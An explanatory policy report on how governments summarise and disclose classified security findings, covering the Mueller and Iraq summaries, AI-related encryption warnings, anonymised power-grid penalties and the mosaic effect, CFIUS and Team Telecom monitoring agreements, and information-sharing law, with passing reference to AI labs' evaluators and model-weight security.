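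In March 2020 Reggie Walton, a federal judge hearing a lawsuit over the redactions, criticized Barr's letter, writing that Barr had "distorted the findings in the Mueller Report". He said Barr's "lack of candor" kept him from taking the Justice Department's word about the blacked-out passages, so he read them himself. That September he ruled that the department had justified most of the redactions, though it had to release some more text.

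### Did an AI model break into classified systems?

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a Senate banking committee hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The tool was Anthropic's Mythos. On 23 June an American official gave the Associated Press a milder account, saying the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

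Testers can find a vulnerability without breaking in, because other defences may still prevent an attacker from using the flaw to get somewhere they should not be. If the official's wording is accurate, the test may have produced a worrying list of flaws to repair without any break-in. Neither account includes how many systems the testers examined, what access they gave the model at the start or how much help it had from people.

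The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell whether Rudd said "broke into" or Warner supplied the phrase. Unlike a white paper, a senator's spoken remark reaches the public without review by people who have read the source.

The difference mattered that month because the administration had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had responded by disabling them for everyone. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government in a letter to lift the order, arguing that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. There is no evidence that Warner's remark prompted the order, but anyone who took it literally would have found the experts' letter hard to believe.

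### Two statements about encryption

AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use. On 2 December 2026 the NSA posted two texts about these discoveries on its website. One seemed alarming and the other reassuring, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

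| | NSA press release | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The NSA alone | The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Main audience | Owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems | The wider public and industry |
| Subject of the warning | The discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" | Recent AI advances only |
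| Size of the threat | "Significant" | Not "immediate and widespread" |
| Advice | "Immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography | Upgrade digital infrastructure "expeditiously" |

Post-quantum cryptography is a newer family of encryption methods that should resist even a future quantum computer.

The statements don't contradict each other. A threat can be significant without being immediate, and the joint statement, read strictly, denies only that the threat is both immediate and widespread. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, suggests in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that an attack might already be possible but so expensive that few organisations could carry it out. Valsorda thinks the agencies wrote the calmer statement for the general public.

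The two audiences also have different things to lose. A spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once it can break the encryption. That matters far more for the name of an informant than for a restaurant booking. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam made this point in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, saying the two texts were "answering different questions".

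This explanation is good but incomplete, because the NSA's warning went beyond military networks and said that critical infrastructure and "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depend on cryptography. A bank's security manager could reasonably have wondered which text to follow. Both recommended upgrading, so in practice the choice affected how much other work to postpone.

Answering that question would have required one of the facts withheld from both texts. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) lists these as which algorithms are affected, how much weaker they have become and what an attack would cost. Even a rough cost would have shown readers how the two descriptions fitted together. An official did, however, tell the Wall Street Journal that the warning did not concern the theoretical result Anthropic had published on 30 November, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA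 Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

Specialists tried to infer the rest from the NSA's accompanying guidance, which told operators to look for certain older methods. Valsorda noticed that the list included 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much web traffic, but not RSA, another common method. He concluded that someone had probably broken or seriously weakened the curves. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA had already preferred the unlisted methods in earlier guidance. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken, and that none was approved for national security systems anyway.

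In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) reported hearing from a reliable source that the elliptic curve P-256 was broken. He warned that specialists call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet read real messages. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that RSA was affected too. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* quotes him as saying, "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet."

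A short statement on 3 December from the standards agency NIST did little to settle the question. The agency said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon set a faster timetable for retiring older ones, but it named no affected algorithm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026), who writes on privacy and security, thinks the assurance covered only Anthropic's published work. He also understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to The Register, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

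By 4 December nobody had published the discoveries, so the public could not check either statement against them. Officials had a better reason for silence than in 2002, because naming a weakened method shows attackers where to concentrate while its users are still replacing it. But their silence also left engineers to decide what to replace first based on rumours and the wording of a checklist.

### How a summary misleads

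These cases show four ways a summary can depart from its source. Some are harder than others to detect from the summary alone.

| What changes | Example | Could the reader tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats disappear | "Little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stocks | No, because a confident sentence looks the same whether the evidence is strong or weak |
| Dissents disappear | The Air Force's view of Iraq's drones | Sometimes, from a phrase such as "most specialists" |
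| Wording changes | The added reference to the American homeland | Only when a second account or the original comes out |
| Officials release selected parts | Half of Mueller's sentence about Russia | Barely; a bracketed capital letter showed that the quotation started mid-sentence |

"Broke into" may belong in the third row, depending on what Rudd told Warner. The December statements don't clearly belong in any row. They described the same danger in two ways and failed to explain how the descriptions fit together.

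### Who should check the summary

Approval by the original authors has been a poor safeguard for public summaries. The intelligence agencies wrote the white paper themselves, and the JIC approved the British dossier. Butler thought that making the JIC's authorship public had been a mistake, since it gave the dossier more authority than the evidence deserved. Barr's department offered to let Mueller review the letter before its release, and he declined.

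Mueller's later objection was more useful because he put it in writing and named what was missing. But the public learned of it only at the end of April, after the redacted report had appeared. Authors should have the right to publish a short objection alongside the summary. That would protect someone in Jones's position, who had the expertise to object but no way to tell voters.

A published list of omissions would take less work. GAO's auditors have to disclose what they leave out and why, whereas the intelligence agencies' rules for tearlines require a summary to be consistent with the full report but don't require such a list. For the white paper, one sentence would have been enough: "We have left out the names of the agencies that disagree, one agency's view of the drones, and some statements of uncertainty." This would have revealed no source. The government released the dissents itself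 in July 2003, so by then, at least, they were not too sensitive to print.

A list of omissions shows readers that something is missing, but may not show whether the missing material strengthens or weakens the conclusion. The caveats Anthropic blacked out in its August risk report have this problem. An official who wants to persuade the public also has little reason to write an honest list. An inspector general or a congressional committee's staff, with access to both the classified and public versions, would be a better choice to write it.

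Access to classified findings doesn't guarantee that anyone will compare them with the public summary. Members of Congress could read the full Iraq estimate before the vote, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond its executive summary.

Agencies can also publish a secret document's own key judgements with their caveats intact, as US intelligence agencies did in December 2007 with an estimate on Iran. They also explained what terms such as "high confidence" meant. The first judgement was that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote explained that "programme" did not include Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which was continuing and is the hardest part of making a bomb. Much of the coverage missed the footnote. Two months later, Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that he would have presented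 the findings differently. The agencies had written the text for experts who already knew about the enrichment, so reproducing it carefully did not help other readers understand it.

Setting a date in advance for releasing the classified findings would help with all four faults. Readers could compare Barr's letter with the original in less than four weeks, but they had to wait more than nine months to check the Iraq white paper, and a war had started by then. The agencies could promise to publish the technical findings on the encryption discoveries once most users have replaced the affected methods. The officials who wrote "significant" and "immediate and widespread" would then know that cryptographers will eventually check both phrases.

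## Power grid penalties and the mosaic effect

When the NSA warned about encryption in December 2026, cryptographers studied its checklist for clues to which methods had weakened. Officials use the term "mosaic effect" for the danger that someone will learn a secret by combining details that are harmless on their own. American electricity regulators have argued about this danger for years, because for a decade they published detailed accounts of utilities' security failures with the names removed.

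### Fines without names

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces security rules for the high-voltage grid, supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). When NERC fines a utility, it files a notice of penalty with FERC. If the utility let trees grow into its power lines, the public notice normally names it. But in its first cybersecurity notices, filed in July 2010, NERC called each offender an "unidentified registered entity".

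NERC asked FERC to treat the offenders' names as critical infrastructure information, a legal category for unclassified details that could help someone plan an attack. FERC's practice was to keep such material secret until someone requested it. According to FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019), nobody requested a name until 2018, so for eight years no official checked whether the secrecy was justified. NERC named only one offender in a cybersecurity notice, a federal power agency whose legal defence depended on its federal status.

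The notices were otherwise quite informative. A summary by the law firm White & Case gives one unnamed utility's region, the rule it broke, and the dates it reported itself and first approved a list of its important computer systems.

In January 2019 NERC announced a record $10 million fine for 127 violations, with a redacted 765-page file. It withheld the utility's name, partly because the utility might find more gaps while overhauling its security. Within a week, *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified the utility as Duke Energy, which served more than 7 million electricity customers. Sobczak and Behr relied on industry sources and explained that they named Duke because those sources credited it with improving its security. They also identified Pacific Gas & Electric as the utility that received the previous record fine, $2.7 million for leaving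 grid plans on the public internet for ten weeks.

In *FERC Should Require Naming the Utility Facing a Record Penalty*, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked FERC to make NERC confirm the utility's name. FERC let the settlement stand that August without requiring this. FERC (2019) noted that its rules let outsiders intervene only if the fined utility asked for a review, and this one hadn't.

### The proposal and the reversal

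By then FERC had received an unprecedented number of freedom-of-information requests for the names. In August 2019, FERC and NERC staff proposed a new format in which NERC would publish each offender's name and keep the technical details secret. They argued that the existing notices were risky because an employee might leak a name, or a reader might deduce it from "seemingly insignificant details". Either would connect a known company to a published weakness.

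The staff conceded that naming utilities might attract more scanning and phishing, but thought the utility's name, the rule violated and the fine alone would not help anyone carry out a focused attack. The Department of Energy (2019) generally supported the plan. Utility trade associations objected that transparency "also can benefit malicious actors", Utility Dive reported. Consumer advocates and state representatives wanted more disclosure.

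In September 2020 the staffs sided with the utilities and went well beyond keeping the names secret.

| | Utility's name | Rule and fine | Account of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from 2010 | Secret | Public | Public, with sensitive parts removed |
| 2019 proposal | Public | Public | Secret |
| Policy from September 2020 | Secret | Secret | Secret |

NERC would ask FERC to protect each entire filing and would stop posting redacted versions, according to S&P Global (2020). After a campaign to release the names, the public lost access even to the anonymous notices.

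FERC and NERC do not appear to have restored them since. FERC still publishes yearly lessons from its own audits, including a report in 2026. In the 2024 edition, FERC staff found that most of the audited organisations' protections met the mandatory rules, but customers can't learn from this how their own utility did.

### Whether a name helps an attacker

Michael Mabee, a grid security campaigner who spent two decades handling information requests for the federal government, sued FERC in November 2019 to obtain about 1,500 names. *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025) counts 141 names released and 1,349 refused, so FERC had disclosed fewer than one in ten. The case was still undecided in January 2025.

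FERC's *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) contains the best argument for secrecy. Some old grid devices accept only four-character passwords and can't be upgraded, so NERC allows exceptions for them. A penalty notice may mention such an exception while describing another fault. Even after the utility repairs that fault, anyone who learns the utility's name also learns that it may still have devices with weak passwords. FERC therefore examined each case separately, considering whether the utility had finished repairs, whether it had since passed an audit, how old the notice was and whether the violation was technical or administrative.

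Mabee replied that all the violations were more than five years old and that NERC had reported every one of them repaired. NERC also publishes a registry of all 1,744 organisations it regulates, with their functions, which he thought would be more useful to a terrorist. The comparison isn't quite an answer, because the registry doesn't show which organisations have struggled to secure the grid.

He had a stronger case with two notices from 6 July 2010. Both concerned the rule on training and vetting staff, and NERC reported the problem fixed in both. FERC released one name in September 2019 and refused to release the other in January 2021. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but outsiders can't see it.

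The released name was Duke's. NERC had fined the company $5,000 in 2010, and Michael Mabee found that the $10 million case included violations of the same standard, which nobody could have noticed from two anonymous notices. He also found four filings in which NERC combined tree-trimming violations with cybersecurity violations and withheld the names for both, although it normally published names in tree-trimming cases.

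Neither side can prove its main claim. Michael Mabee (2019) argued when he sued that if hiding names made the grid safer, "it would have worked by now", but nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the secrecy. Duke's name and redacted file have both been public since 2019, which should test FERC's fear, but only Duke and the agencies can see whether attacks on Duke increased.

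### Where the mosaic argument comes from

American courts developed the idea in intelligence cases. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a case about a former CIA officer's plans to publish his writing, a federal appeals court reasoned that a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may mean a great deal to someone who knows the context. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a suit by antiwar activists over surveillance, another appeals court compared modern intelligence gathering to building a mosaic. It let the government refuse to say whether the NSA had intercepted the activists' messages.

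The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), in which two requesters wanted to know who had carried out the CIA's MKULTRA experiments on controlling human behaviour. The justices let the agency withhold the names of universities and other institutions as well as researchers, because a knowledgeable reader could often identify the researcher from the institution.

The rules on classified information include a narrower version, called classification by compilation. Under President Obama's 2009 order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. For example, the dates of a company's network outages and a list of its suppliers might each be harmless, but together they might show which supplier's equipment keeps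 failing.

An official who applies this rule can see the whole collection and say what it reveals. The mosaic argument is looser, because an agency uses it to withhold one piece on the grounds that a stranger may have the others. FERC's lawyers relied on it in Mabee's case, citing a 2022 ruling that accepted the FBI's version as "logical and plausible".

David Pozen, now a law professor at Columbia, criticised how agencies use the mosaic theory in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted the theory as essentially valid but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. An official doesn't have to know which other pieces an enemy holds, so almost any fact could be the missing one, and a judge who defers to the official has no point at which to stop deferring. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

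Judges had already disagreed about the mosaic argument in 2002, when the government closed immigration hearings for people it had detained after the September 11 attacks. One appeals court rejected the argument because it saw no limit to how far the argument could extend, while another accepted it. The grid regulators' 2020 decision is the sort of result we would expect from Pozen's criticism. They first withheld names that might complete a picture, then withheld all the other information as well.

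### How large a crowd a secret needs

Simple arithmetic can help assess FERC's fear that readers could deduce a company's name from an anonymous notice. Suppose the notice describes one of *n* companies, and each detail in it is also true of a fraction *p* of the others. If the details are independent, the expected number of companies that fit *k* details is 1 + (*n* − 1)*p*^*k*. The table assumes that each detail fits one company in ten.

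| Details published | Companies that fit, out of 1,744 | Companies that fit, out of 5 | Chance that only one of the 5 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,744 | 5 | 0% |
| 1 | about 175 | 1.4 | 66% |
| 2 | about 18 | 1.04 | 96% |
| 3 | about 2.7 | 1.004 | over 99% |

If a utility discloses two fairly unusual details, about 18 companies will still match them. If it discloses three, there is about a 17% chance that no other company matches. Among five frontier AI developers, one such detail will probably identify the company.

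The company is more likely to be identified than the formula suggests. Details often overlap, which makes them less revealing together, but readers can also rule out unlikely candidates. A $10 million fine across several related companies, for example, clearly pointed to a large utility group. Members of a small group can also be identified by elimination. If four of five AI developers deny that a finding is about them, readers can identify the fifth. This would never happen with 1,743 utilities, because all but one would have to issue denials.

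Developers' own publications can also help readers identify them. If a government summary left out the company's name but mentioned contractors who had used a key to reach an unreleased model for two weeks in April 2026, readers could immediately identify Anthropic, which described that incident in its August risk report. The organisations in CISA's anonymous advisories are harder to identify because they belong to a far larger group.

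Hiding the name would also protect an AI company less than it protects a utility. An attacker choosing among 1,744 utilities saves a lot of work by learning which one is weak. A foreign intelligence service that wants model weights can try all five developers, and probably already does.

Anonymity can fail when someone discloses a name, as well as when someone deduces it. Sobczak and Behr got Duke's name from people who knew it, so the case is poor evidence for the risk of deduction. A larger pool of possible companies would not have prevented the disclosure.

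### Reducing the risk

Regulators have several ways to publish more without giving attackers a usable combination, and readers lose something with each.

**Waiting for repairs.** Under the 2019 proposal, NERC would have filed a notice only after the utility had fixed the violation. The staff expected little delay, since most utilities had already finished repairs by the time NERC filed. But waiting hides slow companies for longer than quick ones, so such a rule needs a deadline after which the regulator at least discloses that repairs are overdue. Waiting also doesn't help with weaknesses that can't be repaired, such as the four-character passwords.

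FERC's yearly audit lessons combine results from many utilities, which protects each utility well but leaves customers with nobody to hold responsible. Combining results works badly for a group of only five companies. Reporting that all five failed identifies every one of them, and reporting that three failed tells a reader who knows nothing else that each company has a 60% chance of having failed. Reporting the number of failures in ranges, as is done for surveillance orders, would give readers almost no information because the ranges would have to be so wide.

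Publishing totals repeatedly can also reveal individual results. If a regulator reports that two of four developers failed one year and three of five the next, after a new company joined, readers who assume the first four developers' results didn't change will conclude that the newcomer failed.

NERC historically filed its notices in monthly batches of 75 to 120, so the date of a filing revealed little. A single announcement two weeks after a company's widely reported outage would reveal much more. With five AI developers, even publishing on one fixed date a year would produce a batch of five at most, which would hide the timing but not the company. Readers would also wait up to a year for bad news, and urgent warnings would need a separate route.

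An official could compare each proposed release with everything already public, including the company's own reports and press coverage. FERC did a limited version of this for Mabee, checking each name against the notice it belonged to, and took until January 2022 to finish requests he had made in 2018 and 2019. A wider review would take longer. It would also tend towards secrecy, because the public record only grows and reviewers would rarely get into trouble for refusing a release.

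The compilation rule suggests a way to limit that tendency. Before withholding a fact that looks harmless, the reviewer would have to record which public facts it would combine with, what the combination would reveal and how an attacker could use it. FERC's weak-password example would easily meet this requirement, but a bare statement that the fact might be useful to someone would not. A judge or inspector general could read the record in private to check whether the requirement was met.

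## Foreign investment agreements and outside monitors

When a foreign investor buys into a sensitive American company, the public may never learn that the company has security obligations. By contrast, anyone can look up the 1,744 organisations that must follow the power grid's security rules, though regulators usually won't name the ones that break them.

Two groups of government departments impose these obligations. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and some land for risks to national security. Team Telecom advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses phone networks and undersea cables, and can recommend that it grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Team Telecom* page lists the group's members as the Departments of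 Justice, Defense and Homeland Security.

Both groups often accept conditions rather than oppose a deal. In 2025 CFIUS adopted security measures in about 12% of the cases that companies filed as full notices. CFIUS may require a company to separate its networks, keep certain technology from its foreign owner or accept a government-approved director. At least one department then monitors compliance.

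Some agreements also use third parties. A monitor follows the company's compliance continuously and reports to the government, while an auditor examines it at intervals. The company normally pays both. By law, CFIUS must ensure that an independent monitor has no fiduciary duty to the companies, meaning no legal obligation to put their interests first. This removes one conflict of interest, but the monitor still depends on the company for its fee.

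### Google's cable to Taiwan

Almost the whole history of one Team Telecom agreement is public. In 2017 Google, Facebook and a Hong Kong company, Pacific Light Data Communication, applied to land a cable connecting the United States with Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Philippines. In June 2020 Team Telecom recommended that the FCC reject the Hong Kong company and the Hong Kong landing, but said it would accept the rest if Google and Facebook signed security agreements. The applicants withdrew the application, and Google and Facebook reapplied without the Hong Kong landing.

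Google carried traffic to Taiwan under a provisional agreement while it negotiated the final one, which it signed in December 2021. The FCC granted the licence on 26 January 2022 (FCC, 2022). If Google breaks the agreement, the FCC can fine it or declare the licence terminated.

The text of the U.S. Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* with Google is specific:

- Google must be able to cut traffic between the United States and the cable within 24 hours of a government request.
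- The Hong Kong company may not touch the equipment or operate any of the software on the Taiwan route.
- The agencies must approve anyone who will have unescorted access to the American equipment, except in an emergency.
- Google must keep a log of escorted visitors for at least 18 months.
- If Google believes that the Hong Kong company has tried to influence how it runs the cable, it must tell the agencies within 48 hours.

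Google also had to nominate a security officer, an American citizen eligible for a Secret clearance, whom the agencies could reject. It must normally send the agencies its reasons at least five days before dismissing that officer.

After an agreement takes effect, agencies can check compliance through regular reports, site visits, and audits held once a year or less often. An auditor checking terms like Google's could compare the access log with the list of approved people, or ask engineers to show that they can cut the traffic. The auditor's findings normally go to the agencies rather than into the FCC's public files, so the public can read Google's promises but not how well it has kept them.

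The published agreement gives an attacker little help, because the detailed network map goes only to the government. A lab's promises about protecting model weights could likewise be public, with the sensitive details going only to the government.

### The penalties CFIUS publishes

CFIUS discloses much less. The law makes the information that companies give it confidential, including the fact that they have filed, with limited exceptions. The public version of its yearly report to Congress consists mostly of totals. Congress wants to know whether foreign countries or companies are following a coordinated strategy to buy American firms with critical technology. In the report for 2025, CFIUS wrote that it could not provide "a meaningful summary" of the intelligence agencies' answer without revealing classified information.

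The CFIUS enforcement page lists nine fines since 2018, with an account of each.

| Year | Fine | What the company or its owners did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeatedly broke an agreement, including by failing to set up required security policies |
| 2019 | $750,000 | Failed to restrict and monitor access to protected data |
| 2023 | $100,000 | Missed a deadline for selling the foreign owner's stake |
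| 2023 | $200,000 | Missed a similar deadline |
| 2023 | $990,000 | Twice failed to keep a notice of foreign ownership on its website |
| 2024 | $1.25 million | Filed false statements, including forged documents |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | Removed every independent director, leaving nobody to oversee security |
| 2024 | $18 million | Failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary |
| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly |

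The fines total about $90.8 million, and T-Mobile, the only company named on the list, was fined two-thirds of that. CFIUS had never before named a company it had penalised, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Publishes Enforcement Details, Including $60M Fine of T-Mobile* (2024).

T-Mobile signed its agreement in 2018 because of the foreign ownership that would follow its merger with Sprint, and it disclosed the agreement publicly. CFIUS says it may reveal more when a company has already made information public. The rule protects confidentiality, but it means that whether the public learns a company's name can depend on what the company disclosed earlier rather than on how serious its failure was.

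CFIUS sometimes records a violation in a letter without imposing a fine or taking any other action, generally when the failure was a first offence, inadvertent and harmless. Its examples include a company that failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. The public might never hear about a similar letter concerning an AI model's weights.

CFIUS reported no fines for 2025. The law firm Pillsbury warns in Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* that this doesn't prove there were none.

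Team Telecom's penalties are easier to trace because the FCC publishes its settlements. In a recent case, the satellite communications company Marlink agreed to pay $175,000. A 2022 agreement required the company to notify the Justice Department before giving foreign employees access to American infrastructure or customer information, but the FCC found that Marlink had failed to submit at least 186 employees for vetting.

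The U.S. Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* describes what appears to be this case as the first monetary penalty for breaching a Team Telecom agreement. According to JD Supra's *Data Security Is National Security*, the FCC had already settled with another company, Liberty Latin America, in June 2024 over its Team Telecom commitments. Either way, public penalties are very recent for Team Telecom, which had worked informally for over 20 years before President Trump formally established it in April 2020.

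### How often anyone visits

In June 2020 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on American branches of Chinese state-owned phone companies. Bloomberg Law's *Team Telecom Advice to FCC to Bar China Telecom From U.S* recounts that China Telecom had operated under 2007 authorisations that depended on its keeping written security promises. The investigators found that officials had made only a handful of site visits in more than a decade to the carriers with security agreements. Another carrier, China Unicom, had no security agreement.

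The subcommittee blamed an informal process, too few staff and a lack of legal authority, according to CyberScoop's *Shoddy US government review of Chinese telcos endangered national security*. Executive agencies had recommended revoking China Telecom's authorisations that April, and the FCC revoked them in 2021. Under the agreement, officials had believed for years that they were managing the risk, though they were barely checking it.

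In July 2020 the Justice Department announced that it and other agencies had added staff to monitor agreements, according to a law firm's alert, *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements*. The latest figures suggest that visits are still infrequent.

| | CFIUS, calendar 2025 | Justice Department, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements monitored at year's end | 234 | 209 |
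| Site visits | 40 | 11 |
| Agreements per visit | about 6 | 19 |
| Agreements ended | 23 | 13 |

The columns overlap because the Justice Department monitors some CFIUS agreements as well as Team Telecom's. If the agencies spread their visits evenly, a company under a CFIUS agreement would get a visit about once every six years. They probably visit the riskiest companies more often, and they also use remote reviews and outside audits.

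CFIUS made 79 visits in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2025. MLex (2026) notes that 2024 was exceptional and that the other four years from 2021 to 2025 averaged 39, so the fall looks more like a return to normal than a retreat. The Justice Department's visits fell more abruptly, from nine between October and December 2024 to two in the following nine months.

The Trump administration has also criticised open-ended agreements. In its 2025 investment policy, it prefers actions a company can finish by a set date, such as selling a risky business. That can work when the danger comes from a shareholder, whom the company can buy out. It doesn't suit protecting model weights from theft, because foreign intelligence services will keep trying to steal them for as long as they are valuable.

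### TikTok and the limits of monitoring

The most ambitious monitoring plan of this kind concerned TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. CFIUS began reviewing it in 2019. In August 2022 TikTok submitted a draft agreement under which a separate American subsidiary, with directors subject to government approval, would control Americans' data. The American company Oracle would store the data, inspect the app's source code and build the version that Americans downloaded. Outside auditors would check the arrangement, and the government could suspend the app if TikTok broke certain terms. TikTok carried out much of the plan without a signed agreement and said it had spent more than $2 billion on it.

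Officials rejected the plan as insufficient. They later explained in court papers that the software had about 2 billion lines of code and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them, during which ByteDance's engineers would keep changing the code. Some data would still have reached ByteDance. The government also doubted that it had the resources to detect violations and did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. In December 2022, ByteDance had admitted that employees looking for the source of leaks had improperly obtained journalists' data.

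These objections are persuasive because they hold even if Oracle is honest. A monitor can be competent and loyal to the government and still have more material than it can examine. The centre that tested Huawei's equipment for Britain had similar trouble matching source code to the software in use.

In March 2024 a House committee held a classified hearing and then voted 50 to 0 for a bill that would force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to app stores. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked the intelligence agencies to declassify what they had told Congress, so that TikTok's users could judge it too. The bill became law that April, while most of the evidence was still classified.

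TikTok sued, and the government gave the courts classified evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025 but based its decision on the public record alone. Officials had acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The justices accepted the government's judgement about what China could do with the data of some 170 million Americans. This gave the ruling a stronger public foundation than secret proof would have, since anyone could read the record and disagree.

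President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement, then approved a sale in September 2025. A new joint venture took over the American app in January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake (an investment firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investor) each own 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the law's 20% threshold, and other investors hold the rest. The venture is responsible for American data and content moderation and retrains a recommendation algorithm licensed from ByteDance. ByteDance's side still handles advertising and online shopping.

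The law requires the sale to rule out "any operational relationship" between the American app and its former Chinese affiliates, but leaves the President to decide whether a sale meets that test. A licensed algorithm is hard to reconcile with that requirement, and some members of Congress have questioned the arrangement. The public must rely largely on the President's decision, much as it did with the certifications about Pakistan.

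Oracle is responsible for auditing the venture's compliance with its national security terms. It also owns part of the venture and sells it cloud storage, so it would lose money as both an owner and a supplier if a finding led the government to suspend the app. The venture has promised transparency reports and outside certification against published security standards. These would allow some independent checking if the certifiers publish what they examined, rather than the venture just announcing that it passed.

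### What a private report does for the public

A monitor can help people who never read its reports, because the government can respond to a violation by ordering repairs, imposing a fine or ending a licence. A company that expects an outsider to find a violation also has a reason to avoid or admit it. Colin Costello, a lawyer who once represented the intelligence agencies at CFIUS, told MLex that companies report most violations themselves. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2026) reports that the Marlink case began after the company asked the Justice Department to approve several foreign employees' access.

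Self-reporting is hard to interpret, though. Companies may report their own violations because they know a monitor would catch them, or monitors may be missing the violations that companies don't report. To tell these explanations apart, the public would need to know how many violations monitors found first, and CFIUS doesn't publish that figure. T-Mobile delayed reporting some incidents, so the system can't depend on companies' candour alone.

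A year without public enforcement action therefore offers little assurance about any particular company. The company may have complied, received a private letter, or not been visited. Whether outsiders can read a monitor's findings matters at least as much as who pays for the monitor. Huawei paid for its British evaluation centre too, but the public could read the unfavourable findings.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

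In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic pays for its evaluators from Accenture, just as companies pay for third-party monitors. Because they work on site, the evaluators should be able to notice things that a yearly audit would miss, such as staff switching off a control when it slows their work.

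Anthropic's evaluators are also in a weaker position than a CFIUS monitor. A monitor checks a company against written terms that the government can enforce, while they began work without an agreed standard. If Anthropic disregards them, it faces embarrassment but no fine or loss of a licence, and the same applies to disregarding the auditors under the White House accord.

The evaluators' advantage could be that they can report publicly. They work under a promise from the companies, not under a confidential government review, so a company could agree in advance to let them publish their conclusions, including unfavorable ones, after removing details that would help a thief. Without that permission, the public would again have to trust a private report, and this time the government might not receive it.

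Under its cable agreement, Google must give the government its reasons before dismissing its security officer. AI companies could offer a similar protection by promising to tell the public whenever they end an evaluator's contract or restrict its access, and by letting the evaluator publish its own account. In CFIUS's $8.5 million case, the company's shareholders had removed the people responsible for overseeing its security, which shows why such protections matter.

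## Legal protection for what companies tell the government

Companies under security agreements report most of their own violations, and an AI lab that let government testers in would also have to admit a lot about itself. Its lawyers would first ask who else could read what it admitted, because customers could quote it in a lawsuit, a regulator could base a fine on it, and a rival could seek a copy under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records.

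Three American legal protections reduce these risks. They encourage companies to tell officials more, but the public can't read most of what companies tell them.

### Reports of threats and flaws

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers two kinds of material that companies share voluntarily. Cyber threat indicators are facts needed to identify an attack or a weakness, such as the address of a server that hackers use or a description of an unrepaired software flaw. Defensive measures are ways of detecting or stopping attacks.

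A company that follows the act's procedures can't be sued for sharing this material. The government must withhold it from FOIA requesters, and sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. The act also limits how regulators can use the material, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. They can use an indicator to write better security rules but not to punish the company for its lawful activities. Federal agencies may pass indicators to one another for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, including espionage cases.

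The protection covers only the act of sharing information with the government, so customers can still sue a company over the poor security that let hackers in, as long as they find their evidence elsewhere.

Officials can still publish unclassified warnings based on what they learn, because the act directs agencies to share unclassified indicators with companies and, where appropriate, the public. An overall verdict on a lab, such as "a foreign intelligence service could probably steal the weights", probably falls outside the act because it doesn't describe a particular threat or flaw. The act therefore wouldn't stop officials from publishing such a verdict, but it wouldn't protect a lab that volunteered one about itself.

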